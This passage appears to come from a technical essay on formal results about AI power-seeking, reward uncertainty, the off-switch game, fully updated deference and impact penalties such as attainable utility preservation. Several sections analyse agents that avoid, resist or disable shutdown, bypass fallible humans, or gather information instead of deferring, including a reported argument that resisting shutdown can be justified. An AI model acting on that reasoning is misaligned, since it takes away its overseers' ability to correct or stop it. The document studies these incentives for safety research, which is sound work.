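The size of the gain does depend on n. The larger of two numbers exceeds their midpoint by half the gap between them, so the average value of the hub is 0.5 plus half the expected gap between the mean rewards of x and y. With many reward functions, these means are approximately normally distributed, and half the expected gap is about their standard deviation divided by √π.

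One uniform draw has a standard deviation of about 0.289, and the mean of n draws has a standard deviation of 0.289/√n. With 100 reward functions this is 0.0289, and dividing it by √π (about 1.77) gives the hub's advantage over a dead end, about 0.016. The hub's value falls from 0.667 with one reward function to about 0.516 with 100, while a dead end's value stays at 0.5. Halving the hub's advantage takes about four times as many reward functions.

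The table gives these figures and adds a case in which each step of survival reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. All the figures are direct calculations, not results from a paper.

| Reward functions averaged | Survival best, no cost | Average value of the hub | Average gain over a dead end | Survival best, cost of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.667 | 0.167 | 57% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 0.552 | 0.052 | 34% |
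| 100 | 66.7% | 0.516 | 0.016 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 0.505 | 0.005 | almost never |

Adding options makes up for the smaller gain only slowly. If the hub led to 1,000 lasting outcomes instead of two, survival would be best in 1,000 of 1,001 cases. But if the agent averaged 100 reward functions, the hub's value would still be only about 0.59. Raising it back to 0.667 would take more than 100 million lasting outcomes.

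A smaller gain makes no difference when survival is free. Multiplying all the mean rewards by ten would restore the gap without changing a single choice. It matters when acquiring resources has a fixed cost that every reward function counts in full, because averaging doesn't reduce that cost. If keeping the resources costs c per step, the agent survives only when the better of x and y beats off by more than c on the mean. A cost of 0.1 is a modest deterrent to an agent with one reward function and almost always stops an agent that averages 100. (The cost has to recur, since a single payment disappears from the average over an endless run. An agent that discounts the future would also take a single payment into account.)

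Tarsney likewise separates how likely an agent is to choose power from what it would give up or risk to get it. His strongest notion of power covers situations that expand the agent's available prospects in every direction. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will then accept a small enough risk for more power, and how large a risk it accepts depends on the gain. At the average values in the table, an agent with one reward function would accept up to a 25% risk of an outcome worth 0 to reach the hub instead of a dead end. With 100 reward functions, the limit is about 3%.

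These figures depend on the reward functions being independent. A component they all share doesn't shrink when the agent averages them, and separately trained reward models may have a lot in common.

### Reward functions that cancel out

The rewards (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10) average to (5, 5, 5), so the agent is indifferent between all three outcomes. Permuting the states leaves this average unchanged. The theorem counts only strict preferences, and this agent has none, so the theorem holds but gives no prediction.

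Averaging over a whole orbit always gives every state the same mean reward, because each state receives each reward equally often across the orbit. For example, the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 average to (5, 5, 5). Any exchangeable distribution with finite means, including independent, identically distributed rewards, also gives every state the same mean. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that in such cases, before the agent learns its reward function, its only reason to prefer one policy over another is the POWER it will have when it learns it. An agent that never learns its reward function therefore has no reason to prefer any policy in these cases.

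This is consistent with the table, where survival is best two-thirds of the time for any number of reward functions. A finite sample of random reward functions almost never cancels exactly, and even a tiny difference between the means settles the choice. As the sample grows, the differences approach zero, so any fixed loss of reward from acquiring resources eventually outweighs them. In an exact tie, even the smallest such loss deters the agent.

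Without a cost, the result depends on how the agent breaks ties. The agent survives with probability 1/2 if it chooses at random between the two actions in the start state, and with probability 2/3 if it chooses at random among the three outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes choosing at random among outcomes as one of the procedures that favour the larger set of outcomes.

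Tarsney gives such ties probability zero, because a system that values every outcome equally has, in effect, no final goals. This is reasonable for an agent with one randomly generated goal, but less convincing for an agent that averages reward functions, since two definite and strongly opposed goals can produce the same indifference.

### Units and moral uncertainty

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best for it, but can change which are best for the average. Doubling the second reward function in the cancelling pair gives (0, 10, 20), and the average becomes (5, 7.5, 10), so the agent survives and chooses y. Doubling the first instead gives an average of (10, 7.5, 5), so the agent shuts down.

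The count over joint permutations still holds for any fixed choice of units, because changing the units acts like changing the weights. But the units affect which versions of the set favour survival, so they can determine what a particular agent does.

This problem is familiar from work on how to act under moral uncertainty, when one is unsure which ethical theory is correct. A common proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the theories' scores for an option, each weighted by the agent's credence (degree of belief) in that theory. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning can do this by using that sum as its reward function. They also warn that a theory measured in "micro-utils" would have far too much influence beside one measured in "utils", and that theories such as utilitarianism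 and deontology may have no common scale.

Expected choiceworthiness is therefore another case of averaging, and the same theorem covers it if the scores depend only on states. A rule against lying scores an action, so to meet this condition, each state would have to record whether the agent had lied. The theories must also share a discount rate, but Ecoffet and Lehman note that theories may discount the future differently. A policy's visit distribution f then differs between theories, and the returns no longer combine into the return of a single mean reward function.

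One remedy for the problem of units is to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation. If the calculation uses only the rewards of the three outcomes, permuting the states leaves the standard deviation unchanged and the theorem still applies. Dividing also restores the tie between (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10), whatever units each started in. Ecoffet and Lehman instead measure how much a theory's expected scores vary across the available actions, averaged over the states that the agent encounters. If the resulting scale factors are held constant, their method still maximises one weighted sum. But permuting the rewards can change those factors, and therefore the weights, so the argument from joint permutations no longer guarantees that survival is optimal under most permutations.

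## What changes if the agent learns its reward function only after it has acted?

An agent that never learns which reward function applies has to optimise the average reward function, and shutdown can be optimal for that average even when survival is optimal for every reward function in the set. If the agent instead learns the right reward function after its first move, it has a reason to pick a first move that leaves good options under whichever reward function applies. POWER measures how good those options are on average.

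### Learning first, late or never

Suppose the agent's reward function R is drawn at random from a distribution. The agent may learn R before it acts, after its first move, or never. The table compares these cases in the three-outcome world, for an agent that maximises average reward per step. In the "uniform" column, the rewards of off, x and y are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the "45%" columns, exactly one outcome has a reward of 1, and it is off with probability 45%, x with probability 27.5% or y with probability 27.5%. The figures are direct calculations.

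| When the agent learns R | What it maximises | Expected reward (uniform) | Expected reward (45%) | What it does (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it acts | the best value under each R | 0.75 | 1 | survives 55% of the time |
| After the first move | the average, over R, of the best value still available | 0.667 | 0.55 | always survives |
| Never | the value under the average of R | 0.5 | 0.45 | always shuts down |

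An agent with the same beliefs about its reward function can behave in three different ways, depending on when it learns the function. In the 45% case, an agent that learns late compares a 45% chance that off is right with a 55% chance that x or y is right. It goes to the hub because it will know which of x and y to choose when it gets there.

Expected reward falls from the top row to the bottom, and it can never rise. To see why, take any fixed plan f. Under each R, the best plan for that R earns at least as much as f does. Averaging over R preserves the inequality:

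E[ max over plans of f · R ] ≥ max over plans of f · E[R]

An agent that can choose the best plan for each R does at least as well on average as one that must choose a single plan for all of them. They do equally well only if a single plan is optimal under almost every R in the distribution. Applying the same argument to the plans that remain after the first move shows that learning R after that move is at least as good as never learning it, and no better than learning it before acting.

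If the first move leads to a state s, the late learner's expected value from then on is the average of V(s, γ) over R. This equals the mean reward of s plus γ/(1 − γ) times the POWER of s. So if the possible next states have equal mean rewards, or if γ is close enough to 1, the late learner moves to the one with the most POWER.

The swap argument also applies to this agent. When the options after action a contain a copy of the options after a′, V(a′, R) ≤ V(a, φR) for every R. Averaging both sides over the distribution D shows that the average value of a′ under D is at most that of a under φD. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the agent prefers a, or is indifferent, under at least half of the distributions in every orbit. If D is exchangeable, its orbit has one member, so the agent never strictly prefers a′. In the uniform case, this agent always survives, whereas an agent that learns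 its reward function before acting survives two-thirds of the time.

Late learning also removes the reversal that averaging caused. Under the reward functions (0.7, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), the agent that never learned chose shutdown for an average reward of 0.6. A late learner goes to the hub and then gets 1 whichever function is the true one. But beliefs can still outweigh the extra options, and the late learner would shut down if the chance that off is right were 60% instead of 45%.

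### How long the agent has to wait

Learning the reward function makes a difference only if the agent learns it before settling in x or y, because after that it has no choice left.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli give the general formula. Let t be the random time at which a person reveals R, let s_i be the agent's state at time i, and let R̄ be the average reward function. The expected value of the agent's plan, on a per-step scale, is

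(1 − γ) E[ R̄(s_0) + γR̄(s_1) + ... + γ^t R̄(s_t) ] + E[ γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t, γ) ]

The first term is the average reward that the agent collects before it learns R. The second is its POWER when it learns R, discounted for the delay.

If the person has the same chance p of revealing R at every step, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent should act as if each state had the reward (1 − p)R̄(s) + pE[V(s, γ)] and the discount rate were (1 − p)γ. This makes the problem much easier to solve, since decision problems with hidden information are very hard in general.

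For example, suppose the agent in the 45% case can wait at the hub, where the reward is always 0, and γ is 0.99. Shutting down yields an expected 0.45 per step immediately. Waiting yields nothing until the agent has learned R and moved, and then an expected 0.55 per step. By direct calculation, waiting is better only if p is above 1/22, which means an average wait of less than 22 steps.

The formula assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the person reveals R. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that outside the model, an agent might prevent people from correcting it to pursue its current objective, or might move too far away for people to reach.

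### When the powerful action is usually the wrong one

In the 45% example, the late learner chose the action that was more likely to be optimal. This doesn't always happen. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to more POWER but is less often optimal.

With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the following layout gives the same POWER values and probabilities as that example. North leads to a camp, where the agent can stay permanently or continue to a junction. North-east leads straight to the junction. From the junction, the agent goes to x or y and stays there.

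- The camp gives access to three lasting options (the camp itself, x and y), so its POWER is 3/4, the average of the largest of three uniform draws.
- The junction gives access only to x and y, so its POWER is 2/3, like the hub's.
- The camp has the highest reward of the three in one case out of three, and the agent should then go north.
- In the other two cases x or y is best. Passing through the camp would delay the agent by one step and give it the camp's lower reward in the meantime, so it should go north-east.

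An agent that learns R first therefore goes north-east two-thirds of the time. A sufficiently patient agent that learns R only on arrival always goes north, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. If x or y turns out to be best, as happens two-thirds of the time, it has lost only one step to the detour. But if it had gone north-east and the camp had turned out to be best, it would have lost an average of 1/4 on every later step.

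POWER predicts behaviour better for late learners than for agents that already know their goals. Most agents that learn their reward function before acting would avoid the action that every patient late learner takes.

### The off-switch game

The same inequality can also make an agent accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. The robot has a possible action in mind with an unknown payoff U to the person, and it can do one of three things:

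- act at once, bypassing the person, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it (payoff U) or switch the robot off (payoff 0).

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) presents this as a game in which chance first draws U and only the person sees its value. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Acting at once is worth E[U], and if the robot shuts itself down, the result is worth 0. The average of the maxima is again at least the maximum of the averages, so waiting is never worse than acting at once or shutting down.

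Suppose the robot's belief about U is uniform between −1 and 1. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when U is positive, which happens half the time and gives an average payoff of 1/2. Otherwise the person stops the action and the payoff is 0. The expected payoff is therefore 1/4 for waiting and 0 for either acting at once or switching off.

In the three-outcome world, shutdown destroys options because it happens before the agent has learned anything. In the off-switch game, the robot learns the sign of U from the person's decision, and a working switch lets it stop when U is negative, an option it would lose by disabling the switch.

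The result also requires no symmetry or counting over orbits. Waiting leads to the same two outcomes as the alternatives, so the inequality holds for every belief the robot might have, not just most of them.

### What deference requires of the person and the prior

If the person is rational and the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than the alternatives. If the robot is certain of U, it has nothing to learn by waiting, so it is indifferent between waiting and its best alternative when the person is rational, and prefers to decide for itself when the person might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the person's rationality is limited.

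How many mistakes the robot will tolerate depends on how good it expects its action to be. The figures in the table were calculated for this example, assuming that the person makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability, whatever the value of U, and that the robot's belief is uniform over a range of width 2.

| Range of U | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person makes no mistakes | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
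|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 10% |
| −0.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9025 | 0.3% |

In the last row, the robot still assigns a 5% probability to its action being harmful, but it will bypass anyone who makes more than about three mistakes per thousand decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the action and π′ its slope. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

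σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. They describe a case where deference is a bad idea, in which a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it.

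Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot became less useful once its uncertainty exceeded what the evidence justified. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

For the agent to defer reliably, the person also needs to know enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) studies a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. In optimal play of this game, an agent helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown. More communication never lowers their shared payoff, but adding a limited channel can make the agent defer less.

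In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the model's assumptions about the agent. An agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that the person's response will reveal what people actually want. The inequality relies on the agent maximising expected utility, and some other decision rules can lead an agent to turn down free information.

### When the reward model is wrong

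The off-switch result assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which it isn't. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory of machines that learn a person's reward function by interacting with them.)

In Carey's game, a hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows it. One action eventually yields 2 − 52θ and a safe alternative yields 1. With probability 10%, a programmer's sign error gives the system the formula 2 + 52θ instead. Under that formula, the first action yields 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the system takes it whatever θ is and whatever the person orders. If θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens in 5% of games and contributes −2.5 to the person's expected reward, which outweighs the most that all the other games can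 contribute.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help because, in the terms of the off-switch game, the faulty system assigns zero probability to a negative U. It may be very unsure about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would make stopping look worthwhile, so it treats an order to shut down as a mistake.

Carey finds that hard-coding obedience works better. If the system always shuts down on command, the person can order the safe action first and shutdown second. This earns 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the protection fails if the system can avoid the button. Giving the system the reward it would otherwise have expected when it shuts down works only if avoiding the button lowers its reward. If avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit, the system will do so.

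Carey argues for relying on a small, verified module instead of a flawless prior, because a shutdown button is meant to work when the other safeguards have failed. Designers could make the system uncertain about more things, including the sign of its own reward function. Carey replies that it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, that exact reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable, and that the necessary shortcuts could contain errors of their own.

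### Fully updated deference

The robot defers only while the person is its best source of information. Even a robot with a good prior may have ways to learn that don't involve the switch, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. In the uniform example, a robot that could find out U on its own would get 1/4 on average, but only 1/5 if it waited for a person who errs 10% of the time.

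Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the research agenda of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

Arbital describes an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely and starts to optimise the first. When it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, it concludes that the first function is wrong. It could now optimise the average of the other two, or shut down and let people pursue whichever is right.

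To put numbers on this, suppose that the best compromise scores 0.5 on each remaining function and that people would score 0.6 on the right one. Shutdown is then better than optimising the average. (This requires the two functions to conflict. If one valued paperclips and the other staples, a universe containing half of each would probably beat anything people would do.)

But the AI can also avoid shutdown, work out which function is right, and then optimise it. If success scores 1 and failure 0, an AI that thinks it has an 80% chance of identifying the right function expects a score of 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 from shutdown. Staying on lets it learn late instead of never, so the average-of-maxima inequality now favours staying on over deferring. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

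Making the AI believe that it can't learn from people's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. It has a reason to defer only if it believes that what people do depends on which utility function is right, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If its uncertainty can never be resolved, it optimises the average of the possible utility functions.

Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that resisting shutdown would be the right choice for an AI that updates soundly and whose prior includes the true utility function. Such an AI resists only when it expects to serve people better by continuing. They see the real problem as a bad prior, as in Carey's example. This seems correct, but it concedes most of the objection, because people want an off switch in case the prior is bad. Arbital also grants that a prior which reliably led to people's true values would reduce the whole alignment problem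 to building an AI with that prior.

Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off, and that until then people remain the best source of information about what they want. How long that lasts depends on how quickly the AI can learn what people want by other means.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) questions whether real systems are uncertain in this way. It conjectures that agents usually treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges serious rival views. One is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could make deference stable.

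### Rewarding an agent for what it could still do

Some designers have built the value of future options into the reward function to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. Breaking the vase rules out any later task that needs it, so an agent that values its possible future tasks has a reason to avoid breaking it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) adds a bonus for this. Each possible future task i gives a reward of 1 for reaching a particular goal state, and has probability F(i). In the simplest version, as *Be Considerate* (2021) restates it, the agent's reward in a state where the episode continues is

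r(s) + β(1 − γ) Σ F(i) V_i(s)

where r is the original reward, V_i(s) is the best value attainable on task i from s, and β sets the size of the bonus. In a state that ends the episode, the factor (1 − γ) disappears.

This is close to what an agent that learns its reward function late should do anyway. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli note that it is approximately a special case of their result for a constant chance p of learning the reward function, with every single-goal reward function equally likely.

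It also favours survival, as the late learner does. Suppose the future task in the three-outcome world is equally likely to be reaching off, x or y. At off, the agent has completed one task and can't do the other two, so the sum in the formula is 1/3. At the hub, it can complete either of two tasks in one more step, so the sum is 2γ/3. The bonus therefore favours the hub whenever γ is above 1/2.

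A bonus for keeping tasks possible can also lead an agent to interfere with people whose actions would make a task impossible. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic world, if the agent needs n steps to complete a task and the baseline would need m, the bonus for that task is the smaller of γ^n and γ^m. The agent therefore gets no bonus for a task the baseline couldn't have completed. They prove that in such worlds, when the main task offers no reward, no policy does better than the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

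Direct calculation in the same example, with the same three tasks, shows that changing the baseline can reverse the preference for survival. If the baseline is to survive and go to the hub, the average bonus is 2γ/3 at the hub and 0 at off. If the baseline is to shut down, the average bonus is 0 at the hub and 1/3 at off. Krakovna and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen the baseline and leave that choice to later work.

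### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced, uses a set of reward functions to discourage large changes. For each auxiliary reward function R_i, let Q_i(s, a) be the best value the agent could attain under R_i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. With N auxiliary functions, the agent receives

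R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where R is the main reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value means that the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

For example, suppose two auxiliary reward functions assign (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10) to off, x and y, and use reward per step in place of Q. The attainable values are 10 and 0 at off, and 5 and 10 at the hub. They differ by 5 and 10, for an average change of 7.5. AUP therefore penalises the agent by 7.5λ for shutting down if doing nothing leads to the hub, and by the same amount for surviving if doing nothing leads to off. It favours whatever would happen by default, whether that is survival or shutdown.

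Turner reports that AUP agents with randomly drawn auxiliary rewards still earned their main reward and avoided side effects in small grid worlds, without anyone specifying what counted as a side effect. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli later tested whether such an agent would also do well if it learned its true objective late. They used two grid worlds, with a penalty strength of 0.01 and 20 random auxiliary reward functions. In Options, the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner on its way to a goal. In Damage, it can bump into a person walking back and forth. After 10 steps, the true objective replaced the original one, and they compared the AUP agent's total score with that of an ordinary agent.

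| True objective | Options: AUP's advantage | Damage: AUP's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions | better in 78%; mean 15.59, median 10.27 | better in 49%; mean 1.22, median −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that objective | −2 | −20 |

The large advantages in the second row were expected, since AUP's designers had these test cases in mind. The third row is more informative, because there the AUP agent kept almost all of its ability to pursue the opposite goal. For the random objectives, AUP had a clear benefit in Options and almost none in Damage, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

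These experiments also don't show whether the absolute value matters. A version without it, which penalises gains in attainable value and rewards losses, behaved the same way as AUP in both worlds before the correction. In theory it does matter, because a late learner benefits from gaining abilities and AUP penalises it for doing so. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli found a formula for late learners that resembles AUP, but did not derive AUP as the best policy for such an agent.

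*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of AUP as one of five separate objectives, ranked in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping impact low (the AUP objective), and doing the task. It proves that such an agent accepts correction in a one-round off-switch game with hidden information. For longer interactions, it proves a bound on the probability of a safety violation, even when the agent has learned each objective only approximately. Because deference and access to the switch rank above the other objectives, the agent doesn't need to be uncertain about its task to accept shutdown.

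*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also builds on AUP and treats the main reward function as possibly wrong. It describes a way to scale the penalty when all rewards are positive, by measuring changes relative to the values attainable under the baseline action. Without such a scale, multiplying an auxiliary reward function by ten would also multiply its contribution to the penalty by ten. Averaging has the same problem with units.

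## Do worst-case, voting and bargaining rules over a set of reward functions remove the tendency?

An average of several reward functions is itself a reward function, so the single-goal theorems cover an agent that maximises the average. Other ways of combining goals don't reduce to a single reward function. A cautious designer might use a worst-case rule, so that the agent does tolerably well even under the least favourable reward function in the set. A designer with several users might prefer to combine their goals by voting or bargaining.

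Under most of these rules, the agent still tends to survive. The rules treat all outcomes alike, so swapping the rewards of two outcomes also swaps those outcomes in the agent's choice, which is all the counting argument requires. The exceptions are rules with a default outcome, which the agent keeps unless the reward functions agree on another. If the default is shutdown, the tendency to survive weakens and can disappear.

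### Retargetable decisions

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli show that the swap argument depends on a property they call retargetability, not on the agent being optimal.

Let θ be the input that sets a decision procedure's aim, such as a reward function, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure selects an outcome in the set A. An input favours A over B if f(A | θ) is larger than f(B | θ). Definition 3.5 calls a procedure retargetable from A to B by n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, if three conditions hold for every input θ in an orbit that favours A:

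- each permuted input φᵢθ favours B;
- each φᵢθ is an input that the procedure accepts;
- two different permutations never lead to the same input, even from different starting points, so φᵢθ ≠ φⱼθ′ whenever i ≠ j and θ′ also favours A.

By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then has at least n times as many inputs that favour B as inputs that favour A. This follows by counting, since each input that favours A leads to n inputs that favour B, and no two of these coincide.

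The input can be something other than a reward function. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five permutations, and five of the six inputs lead to B, which is consistent with the theorem. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

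Theorem A.13 applies to a large class of retargetable procedures. Let C be the set of all available options, and suppose that B contains n copies of A, meaning that n different swaps each turn A into a part of B while leaving the other copies in place and C as a whole unchanged. In the three-outcome world, A is off, B is x and y, and the two swaps exchange off with x and off with y. If the agent's choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options, then in every orbit at least n times as many members favour B as favour A.

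Turner and Tadepalli list seven procedures of this kind:

- choosing an optimal option;
- choosing at random among the optimal options;
- choosing the worst option;
- Boltzmann choice, where an option's probability grows exponentially with its utility;
- drawing k options at random and taking the best;
- satisficing, which means choosing at random among the options above a threshold;
- quantilising, which means choosing at random from the top fraction of the options.

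The table gives the chance of survival when the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. Each column covers two of the six arrangements. The figures for best of two and for quantilising are direct calculations, and the rest come from the paper.

| Procedure | Off has 10 | Off has 5 | Off has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose the worst | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
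| Best of two random draws | 44% | 67% | 89% |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Quantilise, top half | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Even an agent that tries to get the lowest reward survives in four of the six arrangements. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to shut down in two of the six, and equally likely to do either in the other four.

The quantilising result assumes a uniform starting distribution over the options. The paper conjectures that it also holds whenever the starting distribution gives every option in B at least as much probability as every option in A. Other starting distributions can reverse it. If the starting distribution puts 80% on off and 10% each on x and y, and the agent samples from the top half of it, direct calculation shows that the agent shuts down with probability 100%, 80% or 60%, depending on whether off has the highest, middle or lowest reward.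 Shutdown is the more likely result in all six reward orderings because the starting distribution already favours off.

### From one reward function to several

Theorem A.13 concerns a single utility function. Extending it to several is a derivation, but the proof barely changes.

A set of k reward functions can be written as a matrix U with one row for each outcome and one column for each reward function. For the pair (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10), the rows are (10, 0) for off, (5, 5) for x and (0, 10) for y. An option is a lottery ℓ that gives each outcome a probability, and ℓU lists the option's expected utility under each of the k reward functions.

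**Permuting ℓ and U together leaves the lists of expected utilities unchanged.** A joint permutation φ moves whole rows of U. The expected utility of ℓ under reward function j is the sum of ℓ(o) × U(o, j) over outcomes o. Relabeling the outcomes in both ℓ and U by φ only reorders the terms of this sum, so (φℓ)(φU) = ℓU.

Let p(X | U) be the probability, given U, that the agent picks an option in X. Suppose this probability depends only on the lists for the options in X and in the full set C. If a permutation φ maps C to itself, then p(φX | φU) = p(X | U), so permuting the options permutes the choice probabilities in the same way.

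**Each matrix that favours A has n partners.** Let Bᵢ = φᵢA be the copies of A inside B, and suppose that U favours A. Because φᵢ is a swap, it turns Bᵢ back into A. This gives

p(A | φᵢU) = p(Bᵢ | U) ≤ p(B | U) < p(A | U) = p(Bᵢ | φᵢU) ≤ p(B | φᵢU)

The two inequalities marked ≤ hold because Bᵢ is part of B. The two ends show that φᵢU favours B.

**The partners are all different.** Suppose that φᵢU = φⱼV, where i ≠ j and both U and V favour A. Since φᵢ leaves Bⱼ in place,

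p(A | V) = p(Bⱼ | φⱼV) = p(Bⱼ | φᵢU) = p(Bⱼ | U) ≤ p(B | U) < p(A | U)

Swapping the roles of U and V gives p(A | U) < p(A | V), which is a contradiction. If i = j, then φᵢU = φᵢV implies U = V.

If *a* members of the orbit favour A, at least *n* × *a* favour B. So at most *a*/(*a* + *na*) = 1/(*n* + 1) of the orbit favours A, and at least *n*/(*n* + 1) favours B or is indifferent.

The proof allows some reward functions to carry more weight than others, since each weight stays with its column when the rows move. It also doesn't require the rule to be equivalent to maximising anything.

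### Rules that treat every outcome alike

The worst-case rule chooses the option whose lowest expected utility, across all the reward functions, is highest. It depends only on the lists, so the result covers it. Suppose two reward functions assign (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10) to off, x and y. The lowest rewards are then 0, 5 and 0, so an agent that must pick one outcome picks x. In four of the six joint permutations, the outcome worth 5 under both reward functions is x or y, and the agent survives. In the other two, it is off. Averaging the two reward functions would instead leave the agent indifferent among the three outcomes.

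The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret under a reward function is the amount by which it falls short of the best option for that function. This rule can disagree with the worst-case rule about a particular set. Under (3, 2, 0) and (3, 10, 0), an agent using the worst-case rule shuts down, because off is worth at least 3 and x might be worth only 2. An agent that minimises its largest regret survives and goes to x, because x falls short by at most 1 and off could fall short by 7. Each rule leads to survival in four of the six joint permutations.

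Voting rules also fit if relabelling the outcomes relabels the winner in the same way. In a plurality vote, for example, each reward function counts as one vote for the outcome it rewards most. This satisfies the condition if the agent breaks ties at random, but not if it breaks every tie in favour of shutdown.

The same goes for choosing one reward function at random and optimising it. For (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10), the agent goes to off or y with equal probability. In the four arrangements where off has a reward of 10 under one of the functions, the agent shuts down half the time. In the other two, it never shuts down.

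Although these rules share the count, the amount that an agent gains by surviving differs between them. Suppose that k reward functions assign independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, and that the agent uses the worst-case rule. The lowest of k draws averages 1/(k + 1), which is the value of a dead end. At the hub the agent takes the better of two such minimums. The two minimums add up to 2/(k + 1) on average, and the smaller of them is the lowest of 2k draws, with an average of 1/(2k + 1). Subtracting gives the larger one, so the gain from reaching the hub is

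1/(k + 1) − 1/(2k + 1)

A worst-case agent's gain from survival is 0.167 with one reward function, 0.043 with ten and 0.005 with 100. An agent that averages 100 reward functions gains about 0.016, so a fixed penalty for survival deters a worst-case agent even more easily than an averaging one.

### Tossing a coin between shutdown and survival

An agent that may randomise can choose to shut down with some probability between 0 and 1. If the middle reward in the example is lowered to 4, the reward functions become (10, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 10). Settling in x guarantees a reward of 4, but tossing a fair coin between off and y has an expected reward of 5 under both functions, so an agent following the worst-case rule tosses the coin.

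In four of the six joint permutations, the coin toss is between off and another outcome, so the agent shuts down half the time. In the other two, the toss is between x and y, so the agent always survives. The agent never shuts down for certain, but it is also no longer true that it "survives in four of six".

The extended theorem still applies if f is the probability of ending in a set of outcomes. Here survival is more likely than shutdown in two of the joint permutations and equally likely in four. Averaged over all the joint permutations, any rule that treats the outcomes alike gives each outcome the same probability. With three outcomes, the average probability of shutdown is therefore exactly 1/3, however much the agent randomises.

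### Voting in stages

Voting can lose its symmetry when the agent holds a separate vote at each decision. Suppose that three reward functions rank the outcomes as follows:

| Reward function | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | off |
| 3 | y | off | x |

Majorities rank off above x, x above y, and y above off. This cycle is an example of the Condorcet paradox, which *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes as a major defect of voting between moral theories.

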